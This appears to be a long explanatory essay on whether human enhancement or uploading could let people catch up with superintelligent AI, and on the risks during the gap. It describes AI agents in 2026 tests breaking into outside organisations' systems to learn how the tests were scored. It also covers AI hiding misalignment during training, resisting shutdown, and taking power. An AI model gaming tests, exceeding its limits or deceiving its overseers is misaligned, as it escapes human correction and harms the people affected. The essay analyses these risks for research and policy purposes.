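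He also lists steps that AI might soon replace, such as testing for toxicity in several animal species, trying a wide range of doses, and recruiting a comparison group when existing records could supply one. Treatments with large effects also need smaller trials. But Amodei expects AI-designed drugs to overwhelm regulators unless governments reform the system first. The economist Tyler Cowen is less hopeful about such reforms. In Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), he agrees with much of Amodei's essay but expects slower progress, because he thinks human failings and legal constraints are bigger obstacles than Amodei does.

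COVID vaccines are a favourable example because, in a pandemic, enough volunteers catch the virus within months to show whether a vaccine works. A treatment that rewires the brain might raise test scores within weeks but cause dementia fifteen years later. Amodei acknowledges a similar problem with ageing, where scientists might double the human lifespan but be unable to tell within the decade.

Better planning could cut the number of experiments. If the ten years consist of five two-year rounds of experiments, and better design reduces the five rounds to two, the physical work takes four years. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that when experiments are the bottleneck, it becomes worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research on designing the best ones.

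Simulation could save even more, and recent mathematics shows how fast AI can move when nobody has to wait for an experiment. In October 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao predicted that AI would probably need until 2050 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with prime numbers. AI took a few weeks, according to Noahpinion's *AI biosecurity* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to thezvi's *AI #196* (2026).

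Tao's mistake is a good reason not to be confident about what AI can't do. But biology has no equivalent of Lean. Noahpinion argues that we can't secure the human body against attack the way we can secure software, because we don't understand the body well enough and can't modify it easily enough. The same two problems make it hard to improve the body.

A simulation might well show whether a drug damages the liver. But to show whether the drug makes a particular person smarter, it would have to reproduce that person's thinking, and a program that could do this would be close to an upload. So AI could probably replace the early safety tests long before it could replace the most important test here, which is whether the drug makes people smarter.

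Uploading would remove most of the later delays. Researchers could change an upload's software, see the result within minutes and restore a backup if the change went wrong. But Amodei doesn't expect the first upload within ten years.

However clever the AI was, children enhanced as embryos would still have to grow up. Manufacturing is easier to speed up, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think robots that build factories and more robots could eventually double industrial output every few years or even months. Even so, if clinics treated a million people in the first year and doubled that number every year, they would need 13 years to reach all eight billion.

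### Months, a decade or never

The earlier growth example shows roughly how these delays affect the gap. In that example, AI starts at 16 times human ability and doubles every two and a half years. Suppose work on an enhancement begins the day AI becomes superintelligent, AI thinks a hundred times faster than people, and a single treatment raises people to AI's starting level.

| Case | Assumption that produces it | Fixed gap | Moving gap |
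|---|---|---|---|
| Months | Physical work takes only three months | Closes after 5 months | AI is 1.1 times ahead at that point |
| About a decade | Physical work takes ten years | Closes after 10.2 years | AI is 17 times ahead at that point |
| Never | Human minds can't reach 16, or the AI doesn't help and people can't do it alone | Never closes | Closes only if AI falls back to the human level |

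In the second case, people reach the level AI had at the start but are still about as far behind as before. Even in the first case, AI starts to pull away again unless people keep improving.

It is also generous to assume that a single treatment could multiply human ability by sixteen. If each treatment only doubles ability, people need four treatments. If each one takes its own ten-year programme, and the programmes run one after another, the fixed gap lasts about 41 years. So a decade is a reasonable guess for the first effective treatment, if the AI is aligned and nobody can simulate a brain, but it is probably too short for the fixed gap.

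Whether people can close the moving gap depends on how often new treatments arrive. AI's ability doubles four times in ten years, so if people get one new treatment per decade, each treatment has to raise their ability more than sixteenfold before they gain any ground. With a new treatment every year, an improvement of about a third each time would be enough. If AI's progress is accelerating, each improvement has to be bigger than the last.

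Amodei might reply that a growing lead matters less than it appears. He expects AI to keep getting smarter quickly, but thinks that what it can achieve will depend more and more on things intelligence can't supply, such as experimental data. Being seventeen times behind might then be less of a disadvantage than it sounds. I don't put much weight on this, because a far more capable AI would also be better at getting around those limits.

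### The AI has to be aligned

Amodei's 2024 essay describes what could happen if everything goes right, and he treats unaligned AI as a separate subject. That is fair in an essay about benefits, but his 5 to 10 years doesn't estimate how long the gap will last, because an AI that didn't care about people would have no reason to enhance them.

People disagree about how likely the condition is to hold. In a follow-up to his September essay, Amodei wrote that with the right choices, people can make the risks of AI "very small". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), complains that Amodei asserts such claims more than he argues for them. MacAskill and Moorhouse explain why it would be hard even to know whether the condition holds. Developers currently rely on people to spot and penalise a model's bad behaviour, which stops working once people can't recognise the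 behaviour as bad. A misaligned AI might also behave well during training so that it could gain power later.

Amodei believes that an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. Anthropic's much smaller first step is to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants AI companies to stop altogether, calls this step inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). In his example of six model generations, the waits would add up to 12 weeks.

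The argument is also partly circular. One reason to want enhanced people is that they might help check whether a superintelligent AI is aligned. If only an aligned superintelligence can produce them, they will arrive too late to check the first one. Weaker AI might speed up enhancement research earlier, which would avoid this problem, but it would help less.

### Accepting a design nobody can check

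Even if the AI is aligned and offers people a treatment that would make them far more intelligent, they would have to decide whether to let it change their brains without being able to follow its reasons. No program can check that a change to the brain does only what its designer claims. By contrast, mathematicians don't have to trust Claude, or even understand the whole proof, when it comes to the Riemann hypothesis, because a much simpler program can check the proof.

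People could partly judge an AI's medical treatment without understanding it, by giving it to volunteers and watching what happened. Doctors used general anaesthetics for well over a century without knowing how they worked, because they could see that patients fell asleep and woke up again.

That works well against accidents, but less well against a designer that knows how the trial will be run. An anaesthetic has no intentions, but a misaligned AI could design a treatment that passed every test and had its real effect years later, or only once most people had taken it. The treatment might change what people want as well as how they think. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that advances in neuroscience or brain-computer interfaces could let religious believers make their own and their children's faith almost impossible to change. If a treatment made people trust the AI more, the volunteers would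 probably report being very happy with it.

Another AI could examine the design, but people would then have to trust that AI. People could also compare the volunteers with a group who remain unenhanced. This would reveal illness or a change of personality, but the unenhanced group might not be able to tell whether a volunteer's strange new opinions came from better reasoning or from tampering.

Long trials are therefore more than an inconvenience, because they would provide most of the evidence people have about a treatment. Replacing them with an AI-designed simulation would save years, but people would then have to trust the AI about the test as well as the treatment. They would have to take the most on trust if the gap closed within months.

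They would also have to make these decisions quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration in technology to people being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day while technology advances at its usual pace. AI advisers might help, but people can't determine whether to trust an AI's design just by asking the AI.

A more cautious approach would be to start with small changes, watch the first volunteers for years, and let them help examine the next design. Each group would be a little better than the last at judging the AI's offers. With four doublings and ten years of physical work for each, this schedule would take about 41 years, and AI would presumably keep improving throughout.

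## What could go wrong while AI is ahead?

If people took 41 years to catch up in cautious steps, they would live alongside AI they couldn't fully understand for all that time. Even the fastest schedules include some years like this. Only one of the six main dangers in those years requires AI that disobeys.

| Danger | Does it need misaligned AI? | Would enhanced humans remove it? |
|---|---|---|
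| AI systems with goals of their own take control | Yes | Only if they keep up with the newest AI |
| A small group seizes power with obedient AI | No | No |
| New weapons arrive before defences | No | No, though defences might come sooner |
| Institutions decide too slowly | No | Partly |
| People lose influence because nobody needs their work | No | Only if they are also as cheap as AI |
| Early choices become permanent | No | Not if they arrive after the choice |

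### AI systems that take control

Developers train an AI by rewarding behaviour they like, and it ends up with whatever goals happen to produce that behaviour. In situations that training never covered, those goals may lead it to do things the developers didn't intend. An AI that plans far ahead also has a reason to gather money and computing power, and to stop people from switching it off, because almost any goal is easier to reach that way. It needs to behave well only until it is strong enough to win a conflict with people.

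AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes two dangers. A superhuman AI might destroy humanity quickly, through inventions or strategies nobody foresaw, or it might slowly accumulate power and resources because it is better than people at getting them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would have a reason to kill everyone and be able to do it. Adler, in his review of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, stresses that their argument is not about today's systems and doesn't apply if progress stops short of superintelligence.

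Every step of the argument is plausible, but none is certain. Training might produce AI that cares only about finishing its current task, and such an AI would have no reason to want control of a country. This objection is good but limited, because AI companies are training their systems to work independently on longer and longer projects. Customers are in effect paying them to remove the short-sightedness that would keep the systems safe.

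During tests in 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the computer systems of real organisations that were not meant to be part of the tests. METR's August investigation of the largest case found that about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, and that the attack's main purpose seemed to be finding out how the test was scored.

These incidents show that AI well short of superintelligence can ignore limits that get in the way of a task. They don't show that it has lasting goals of its own or could keep people from stopping it. According to Outlook India, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that current systems can't yet evade monitoring, follow long-term plans and resist shutdown well enough for people to lose control of them. The report came out in February, before the incidents, but people still contained the agents. A superintelligence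 would have those abilities more or less by definition. How it would use them is an open question, and agents cheating on a test are only weak evidence of the answer.

Enhanced people could spot deception that others would miss, but only if they had caught up with AI as it kept improving. Christiano forecasts that AI could take over within six to twelve months, which would be too soon for any form of enhancement to be ready.

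### A small group with obedient AI

Seizing a country has always taken a lot of people. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to keep the offices running, and any of them can refuse or talk. If, for illustration, each person in a plot had a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, a plot of 300 people would stay secret only about 5 per cent of the time, compared with about 90 per cent for a plot of ten. AI that did the work of the other 290 would remove most of the protection that comes from needing so many people.

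This danger grows as AI becomes more obedient, because an AI can be aligned with its makers without being aligned with humanity. An AI perfectly aligned with ten plotters would help them carry out their plot.

Power can also concentrate slowly and legally. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) finds that AI makes authoritarian practices cheaper, extends their reach and hides who is responsible for them, but doesn't create them. Watching a whole population used to require many informers, for example, and now requires far less labour. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* adds that people already in authority might remove the safeguards once these became inconvenient. It leaves open how hard the problem is to solve, but doesn't describe it as hopeless.

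*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects that concentrated power is not yet a catastrophe, and reasonably asks anyone who predicts one to explain how the power becomes harmful and why the usual corrections fail. The most important correction is probably competition, since a group with powerful AI would face rivals who had it too. How well competition works depends on how fast AI improves. A company six months ahead of its nearest rival has AI about 15 per cent more capable if AI doubles its ability every two and a half years, but eight times as capable if it doubles every two months.

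In a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a reader argues that the danger is worse because plotters who use AI in place of people have to trust it, with few people left to watch it. If the AI turned out to be misaligned, the plotters would have helped it take power. An attempt at either a human coup or an AI takeover therefore makes the other more likely.

Making people more intelligent wouldn't prevent any of this, and the group with the best AI might well get the best enhancements first.

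### Weapons before defences

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists several ways the world might become more dangerous as AI nears the human level. Specialised systems could spread the ability to make new bioweapons or run vast swarms of autonomous drones. AI could also disrupt politics, or raise the stakes between countries until they went to war. Bostrom thinks that if death rates change sharply around this time, they are more likely to rise than fall. Most people die of age-related and other medical conditions, and new treatments have to go through long trials, whereas an attacker doesn't need a regulator's approval.

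The earlier formula for research time explains why defence could lag. Suppose AI cuts the time needed to design a new virus to one day, and does the same for its vaccine. The attacker still has to grow one batch and release it, which might take two months. The defenders have to notice the outbreak, then manufacture and administer billions of doses, which might take a year. AI has sped up the design work on both sides, but the defenders have more physical work left.

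Attackers need only one success, but defenders can prepare for many attacks at once by stockpiling masks, filtering the air in buildings and monitoring sewage for new viruses. Governments also have far more money and computing power than a terrorist group. Bostrom expects that aligned superintelligent AI could counter new bioweapons and help countries avoid war. The worst period may therefore be when AI can already help attackers but people don't yet trust it to run the defence.

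If that is right, holding AI at a nearly superintelligent level for a long time has its own drawback. Enhanced people might design defences sooner than ordinary people, but they would still have to manufacture and distribute them. Some enhanced people might also side with the attackers.

### Institutions that decide too slowly

If a legislature takes two years to pass a law about AI, and the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every four months, as Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated in April, that length will grow 64-fold before the law passes. The law would then be written for systems that have already been replaced. Common Dreams reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, thinks the US Congress has "maybe a year" left to act.

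Slow decisions also encourage companies to stop having a person check every choice, for the competitive reason niplav gave, and armies have an even stronger reason. The decisions then come from a small number of systems. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together supplied 88 per cent of the AI models that businesses used through programming interfaces. Copies of one model can all make the same mistake at once, whereas human employees tend to make different mistakes at different times.

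Institutions don't have to keep up with every new model, though. A rule that forbids training a system above a certain size without a licence works as well for later models as for the first, and governments can act within days when they are frightened enough. They can also use AI to draft rules and watch for violations. But they would need to agree on such a rule beforehand, and so far they have mostly agreed on voluntary ones.

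Smarter legislators would only partly solve the problem. They might see earlier which rules they need, but parliaments are slow because their members have to consult, bargain and face elections, and being smarter wouldn't shorten any of these by much.

### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control of their societies without any AI disobeying or anyone staging a coup. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests as well as they do for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and these systems can't run without people. The second reason is easy to overlook because no society has ever been able to do without people.

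A government needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so even a dictator has a reason to keep most people fed, educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies, because their autocratic governments had to invest in education. A state that funded itself with taxes from AI companies and defended itself with machines would have much less reason to care what its citizens thought.

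In the United States, about 60 per cent of income goes to workers, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. If AI replaces the workers, their wages stop, and they can't keep directing the economy with their spending unless somebody gives them money. People may not see this coming. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise during the early years of automation, then collapse before AI has taken over every task.

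Companies that profit from replacing workers with AI can spend those profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which makes it harder for a government to keep job protections in place. Cultural resistance might also be weak if AI systems wrote most of what people read and were many people's closest friends.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable while their share of influence shrinks. Suppose human spending is 70 per cent of the economy and grows by 3 per cent a year, while the other 30 per cent increasingly serves AI-run businesses and grows by 30 per cent a year. After 15 years, people spend 56 per cent more than before, but their spending is only about 7 per cent of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle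 to afford necessities.

All of this could happen even if every AI system does what its owner asked, so Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning individual systems won't be enough. They also say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback that makes things worse. People also notice what is happening to them and fight back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers did the same in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. The workers whom AI threatens now are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to take different paths, so a single worldwide decline is unlikely.

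Jedlička is right that the account leaves out too much politics, which makes a smooth decline less likely. But his examples don't show that resistance would succeed. He concedes that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect, even though employers still needed workers. Later protesters may not have that advantage, and strikes depend on it. If the argument about AI labour is correct, people have the most power to resist before AI can replace them, when they have the least reason to. Jedlička's own forecast is not very reassuring either, since he thinks fear of advanced AI could cause major social conflict before such AI exists.

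Enhancement could in principle make people useful again, but employers compare price as well as ability. If a person matches an AI that costs a few dollars a day to run, that person's work is worth a few dollars a day.

### Wang's warning about a "handover"

On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned on X that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" (quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*). He argued that AI is already intelligent enough to surpass people in every field and lacks only specialised know-how, "plumbing" and experiments. Research could then move faster than people can understand or monitor.

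Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control of unconstrained recursive self-improvement, or of AI a thousand times smarter than they are. Giella (2026) reports in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* that Wang also criticised his industry's habit of treating superintelligence as inevitable. The word "handover" fits this criticism because it describes something people do and could decline to do.

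Common Dreams reports that Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with most of Wang's post but pointed out that Wang offered no solution and never said Meta would slow down. Wang replied to doubts about his company by citing Meta's months-long delay of its Muse model. He also said that Mark Zuckerberg had called on all AI companies to devote most of their computing power to serving customers rather than to recursive self-improvement.

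Wang has access to unreleased models, so his opinion about how close superintelligence is deserves some weight. But it is still an opinion, and neither the thousandfold figure nor the numbers in this reference's growth table are measurements. His admission that he can't picture people staying in control deserves more weight, because his job is to build superintelligence.

### Choices that become permanent

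Jedlička illustrates lock-in with the British Parliament's decision in 1846 to settle a dispute between railway companies by fixing the width of new track. Lock-in happens when so many other things depend on a choice that it becomes hard to reverse, whether or not it was the best one.

Choices about AI might last even longer. An early decision about what a model should value or refuse can pass to its successors, leaving what Jedlička calls "foundational imprints". With recursive self-improvement, AI systems themselves would pass these on. A government that relied on these systems could also avoid what usually brings bad governments down. Rulers die, soldiers change sides, and Kulveit and colleagues note that societies which failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed because they still depended on people. AI guards wouldn't grow old or change sides, and the government might not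 need its people.

People with good intentions and aligned AI could still make a permanent mistake. For example, someone in 1800 who tried in good faith to set society's values permanently would probably have left out women's right to vote.

Still, people have often called an arrangement permanent and been wrong. In 1886, railway companies in the American South moved the rails on thousands of miles of track over two days, once they wanted to match the rest of the country. Jedlička expects AI's course to branch and reverse too. But the railway companies could change their tracks because they still owned them. Lock-in is most worrying when some other danger has already taken away people's power to reverse their decisions. Enhanced people who arrived later might fully understand the mistake and be unable to correct it.

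### How danger adds up over time

A state risk accumulates for as long as a situation lasts, while a transition risk comes once, from making a change. Asteroids are a state risk because every year brings another chance of a collision. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction to Bostrom's 2014 book, which calls transition risks "step risks". Bostrom's 2026 paper compares the two kinds to heart disease, which adds a little danger every day, and heart surgery, which carries most of its danger in a few hours.

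A state risk of 2 per cent a year leaves a 98 per cent chance of avoiding disaster each year, so the chance of disaster over n years is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. The table also shows the total risk when catching up carries a single transition risk of 10 per cent. All the percentages are invented.

| Length of the gap | State risk only | State risk plus a 10% transition risk |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 6% | 15% |
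| 15 years | 26% | 34% |
| 41 years | 56% | 61% |

The transition risk is 10 per cent however long the gap lasts. Shortening the gap from 15 years to three cuts the state risk by 20 percentage points, which is a strong reason to hurry. But hurrying might mean skipping trials or trusting an AI's designs too soon, which would raise the transition risk. In the example, the three-year gap is safer only while the transition risk stays below about 29 per cent.

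The result also depends on whether the yearly danger stays the same. If it starts at 2 per cent and halves every year as people build defences, the total is about 3.5 per cent over three years and just under 4 per cent over 15. Shortening the gap from 15 years to three then hardly helps, because most of the danger comes at the beginning.

New weapons are the clearest state risk of the gap. A takeover by misaligned AI looks more like a transition risk, since a lot depends on whether the first superintelligence is aligned. *Superintelligence 27*, notes from the reading group on Bostrom's book, reports that Bostrom judged the dangers of waiting for AI to be low compared with this risk. But if companies keep releasing more capable systems, every new generation is another transition. Two generations a year with a 1 per cent risk each add up to 26 per cent over 15 years, just like the state risk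 in the table. Gradual disempowerment fits neither kind well, because it builds up over time instead of having some chance of happening each year, and it can go further if the gap is longer.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* gives a rule for when to stop waiting. It concerns the release of superintelligent AI, but applies just as well to a risky enhancement that would end the gap. Let d be the yearly state risk and k the rate at which extra research reduces the transition risk. Waiting is worthwhile until the transition risk has fallen to:

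d ÷ (d + k)

If the state risk is 2 per cent a year and research removes a tenth of the transition risk each year, waiting is worthwhile until the transition risk falls to about 17 per cent. A treatment that starts with a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe should therefore be delayed for about six years.

The formula assumes that the state risk ends once people catch up, but most of the dangers described here would at best shrink. If enhancement removed only half of the 2 per cent state risk, the right value of d would be 1 per cent, and people should wait until the transition risk was about 9 per cent, which would take around twelve years instead of six. There is therefore less reason to rush enhancement if enhanced people could do little about the dangers of the gap.

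Not everyone would use the same d. A government that feared a rival's attack might estimate its own yearly risk as far higher than humanity's, and under the formula it should then go ahead much sooner. Making a treatment somewhat safer could even increase the total danger if the risk became acceptable to that government but not to everyone else.

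## Would people who matched AI be safe, and would they still be themselves?

The rule for when to stop waiting assumed that the danger falls once people catch up with AI. That depends partly on how catching up changes people. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) lists four possible outcomes for people after AI overtakes them: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. In isolation, people and superintelligent AI have little or no contact, perhaps because one side lives in a virtual world. In inferiority, they share a world and people are the lesser party. In integration, people become superintelligent too.

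Chalmers arrives at integration mostly by ruling out extinction, isolation and inferiority. Extinction is obviously bad, and isolation would mean turning away from progress elsewhere. Inferiority may be unworkable because AI would run so much faster than people, and he thinks being inferior could make human lives far less significant. He would rather people were AI's peers, even if the AI valued human happiness above everything else. He thinks being peers will probably require giving up the biological brain entirely in the long run.

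To be AI's peers, people would have to close the moving gap. If they closed only the fixed gap, they would be much more capable than before but still in Chalmers's third outcome. Integration could also end the person it was supposed to improve, or produce someone the rest of humanity had reason to fear.

### Replacing a brain piece by piece

Chalmers thinks the safest method is gradual uploading. The version he describes uses tiny devices that don't exist today. Each device enters the brain, attaches to a neuron and learns how that neuron responds to its inputs. Once the device can reproduce the neuron's responses, it replaces the neuron, and this continues until no biological neurons are left. The person can stay awake throughout, and behaves exactly as before because every replacement does what the original did.

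The first worry is whether the result would be conscious. Some philosophers think only living tissue can be, while functionalists think consciousness depends on how the parts are organised. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, supports the functionalists by asking what could happen to someone's experience as their neurons were replaced. If it vanished suddenly, replacing one neuron, or even part of one, would take the person from a full mental life to none. If it faded, the person would at some stage see only in black and white, say, but sincerely insist that colours looked as bright as ever. He finds both very hard to believe, so he concludes that experience would continue.

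The argument assumes that a device can copy everything relevant about a neuron's behaviour. Chalmers also predicts that once people have friends and relatives who are partly uploaded, hardly anyone will doubt that these uploads are conscious. He is probably right, but this lack of doubt wouldn't be much evidence of consciousness, because the uploads would say the same things whether or not they were conscious.

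The second worry is whether the upload would be the same person. A twin whose brain matched yours molecule for molecule would be conscious just as you are, but would still be someone else. Chalmers gives one argument that the upload would be the same person and one that it would not.

Suppose a machine scans Dave's brain without harming it and starts an upload. Dave is still sitting there, so the upload seems to be a copy. It is hard to see why destroying Dave's brain during the scan would turn the copy into Dave, so destructive uploading looks like death. Now suppose surgeons instead replace 1 per cent of his brain every month for 100 months. He doesn't plausibly die in any of those months, so he seems to survive. If he can survive a replacement that takes years, he should also survive one that takes hours or seconds, and perhaps one that happens all at once.

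One answer is that Dave survives as whichever later being is most closely related to him. The upload is then Dave if his old brain is gone and a copy if it isn't, so his survival depends on what happens to a different body, which many people find odd. Another answer is that the gradual stages matter, just as a ship stays the same ship if its planks are replaced one by one, while a duplicate built from scratch is a new ship. Chalmers leans towards thinking that people survive destructive uploading, but he would hesitate to try it. He is reasonably confident only about gradual uploading. Unfortunately, brain-mapping research is mostly developing the destructive kind, in which technicians cut up a dead brain.

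Philosophers disagree about a similar case, in which a teletransporter destroys a body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Chalmers reports a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers that asked about this case and about what makes someone the same person over time.

| What makes someone the same person | Share who accept or lean towards this | Of these, call teletransportation survival | Call it death |
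|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity, such as memories and character | 34% | 67% | 22% |
| A living brain or body | 17% | 12% | 70% |
| Some further fact beyond both | 12% | 33% | 47% |

Overall, 38 per cent chose survival and 31 per cent death. When the 2020 PhilPapers survey asked directly about uploading, just over half chose death and about a quarter chose survival. These results don't settle whether a person would survive uploading, so anyone who did it would be risking their life.

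### Schneider's objection to merging

Susan Schneider, a philosopher at Florida Atlantic University, argues in *Artificial You* (2019) that merging with AI could end the life of the person who chose it. Kurzweil and others who hope to merge with AI tend to think of a person as a pattern of information, which could survive a move from neurons to chips. Schneider replies that enhancement changes the pattern. Someone who gains new senses, loses old habits of thought and thinks a thousand times faster may, by the enthusiasts' own theory, be a different person. She also warns that chips might not support consciousness.

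The argument for gradual uploading doesn't show whether people who matched AI would still be themselves, because it covers only replacements that work exactly like the originals. A person's brain would have to work differently to match a superintelligence.

Chalmers briefly considers enhancement. He thinks it is reasonable to say that a person survives if their mind changes one component at a time and each stage has reasonable psychological continuity with the last. The philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished direct psychological connections, such as remembering a particular day, from the chain they form when they overlap. If each enhancement preserves 90 per cent of someone's memories, habits and aims, only about 0.5 per cent of the original remains after 50 enhancements, but every stage is strongly connected to the one before. Theories based on psychological continuity generally count this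 as survival. They more or less have to, because otherwise they could imply that a woman of ninety is not the same person as the five-year-old she once was, with whom she may have very little in common.

Parfit went further and argued that identity isn't what matters. If Dave's brain were split and each half worked in a separate body, neither resulting person would be Dave, but both would have the connections to him that make survival worth wanting. On this view, people considering an enhancement should ask how much of what they care about would remain, rather than at exactly what point they would cease to exist.

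This is a good reply to the claim that merging must be death, but it does little to reassure someone who cares about keeping their memories and aims, because nearly all of those are gone by the end. Pace also matters. A cautious programme of four doublings over 41 years gives people time to take in each change, but closing the moving gap takes larger or more frequent changes. The people who kept up with AI would therefore have the weakest claim to have stayed themselves.

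### Would enhanced people keep their values?

Even someone who survives enhancement might come to want different things. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, another page accompanying their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this isn't a major problem for modest enhancement. They reason that enhanced people would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else, whereas an AI thinks differently and has different motives, even if its training makes it sound human. They do worry that enhanced people might seize power, but they think this risk is manageable if those people start out visibly altruistic, become smarter slowly, and work in an institution with good incentives.

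The word "modest" limits this argument. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind people one or two steps beyond Einstein, who they hope could solve alignment. They say explicitly that these people wouldn't need to hold themselves together while becoming vast superintelligences, but people who matched AI would need to.

*Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* gives a more general version of the argument. If a being's values depend fairly smoothly on how it is built, and humans have pretty good values now, then slightly altered humans will have pretty good values too. The essay adds that most people strongly disapprove of killing and theft, and that society has long experience of raising children. Its idea of a good outcome is unusual, though, since it says that enhanced people killing everyone else would be very bad, "but it would still be a human future".

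The essay replies to *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (Millidge, 2025), which argues that genetically enhanced people would be harder to align than AI. Humans already have selfish drives, and clever ones can deceive others for years. Developers can pause an AI, read much of its reasoning, restore an earlier version or test a thousand copies, but they can do none of this with a person. An experiment on how genes affect character would take about 20 years. Because people vary, aligning one person would not help align the next.

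Millidge also denies that human biology gives people special access to good values. He thinks the values we most want AI to have, such as fairness and cooperation, come mainly from culture, which an AI can learn from text. Enhanced children would grow up in that culture too, so if he is right, we have more reason to be hopeful about AI but no new reason to distrust the children.

Some critics use Yudkowsky's own reasoning about AI to argue against enhancement. They say that if we shouldn't trust a powerful mind without understanding how it works inside, we shouldn't trust an upload or a person with an IQ of 300, because we don't understand human brains in that way either. The usual answer is that many people really do care about others and would probably still care if their brains changed only a little, whereas an AI may behave well for reasons that have nothing to do with caring.

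That answer is convincing for small changes, but nobody has any evidence about large ones. Almost all the evidence that people are decent comes from people who needed others and could not overpower them, and Millidge points out that great wealth or power tends to make individuals worse. An enhanced person might keep all their values and still behave differently once nobody could stop them.

Uploads could differ from the original person from the start. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, explains that the rules by which neurons change over hours and days depend on proteins, hormones and genes that current models mostly leave out. Antidepressants and lost sleep can alter how people feel and learn, so an upload with slightly wrong rules might resemble someone who had taken a drug for years. According to the memo, it is quite possible that the upload would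 be "effectively drunk or insane". Such an upload could pass a short conversation test and still gradually become a different person.

Unlike other enhanced people, uploads could be paused, copied and restored from a backup, which removes several of Millidge's objections. These features would make uploads easier to control and so safer for other people, but they would also put the uploads themselves in danger. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* points out that someone could edit or erase an upload, or make illegal copies.

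### Who goes first?

Enhancement also won't reach everyone at once. In the discussion below *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, one reader worried about a separate class of very intelligent people. Another participant agreed that this would probably be bad, but thought it unlikely within a few generations. They argued that genetic enhancement spreads slowly and visibly, parents want different amounts of it, and genes only partly determine intelligence, so ability would vary continuously, without a sharp divide.

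That is plausible if the gains are small. Suppose enhanced people gain 15 IQ points on average and vary as much as everyone else. An ordinary person picked at random would still outscore a random enhanced person about 24 per cent of the time. With a gain of 100 points, that falls to about once in 800,000 comparisons, and there would be a continuum only if many people had intermediate gains. Adoption could also be fast with enough money. Millidge calculates that at $100,000 per child, a trillion dollars a year would pay for 10 million enhanced children a year, though he thinks the technology is 15 to 30 years away.

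Speed and copying would let uploads pull ahead much faster. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, an article about the economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, suggests that this might make them very powerful. A thousand copies of the first upload, each running at a hundred times human speed, would do 100,000 years of work in a year. If someone else took a year to produce a second upload, the first upload or its owner might already have decisive power.

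Copying also changes the effect of choosing the wrong person. If one person in a hundred would abuse this much power, about ten of a thousand different enhanced people would be dangerous, and the other 990 could try to restrain them. With a thousand copies of one upload, there is a 1 per cent chance that all of them are dangerous. The variation among people that Millidge complains about is therefore also partly reassuring.

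The memo's estimates make a decisive first upload look unlikely, at least on current hardware. An upload would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips, costing $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and could run at up to about five times human speed. Its speed is limited because the simulation has to update every neuron each tenth of a millisecond of the upload's time, and all the chips must finish one step before any can start the next. At a hundred times human speed, each step would last a microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the network. By the memo's central estimate, 1 per cent of the world's AI chips in 2027 could run about 50 uploads. At five times human speed, they would do the work of 250 people, who would be far cheaper to hire.

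The memo's writer worked out these rough figures with a lot of help from Claude, and they would change as hardware improved. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that emulation is probably safer if it comes sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. If the number of uploads the world's chips could run doubled every two years (an invented rate), a twenty-year delay would allow about a thousand times as many copies at the start.

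They also suggest, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. More scans would then be ready when emulation first worked, so there would be more uploads at the start. With many different people among them, it would be harder for one to dominate.

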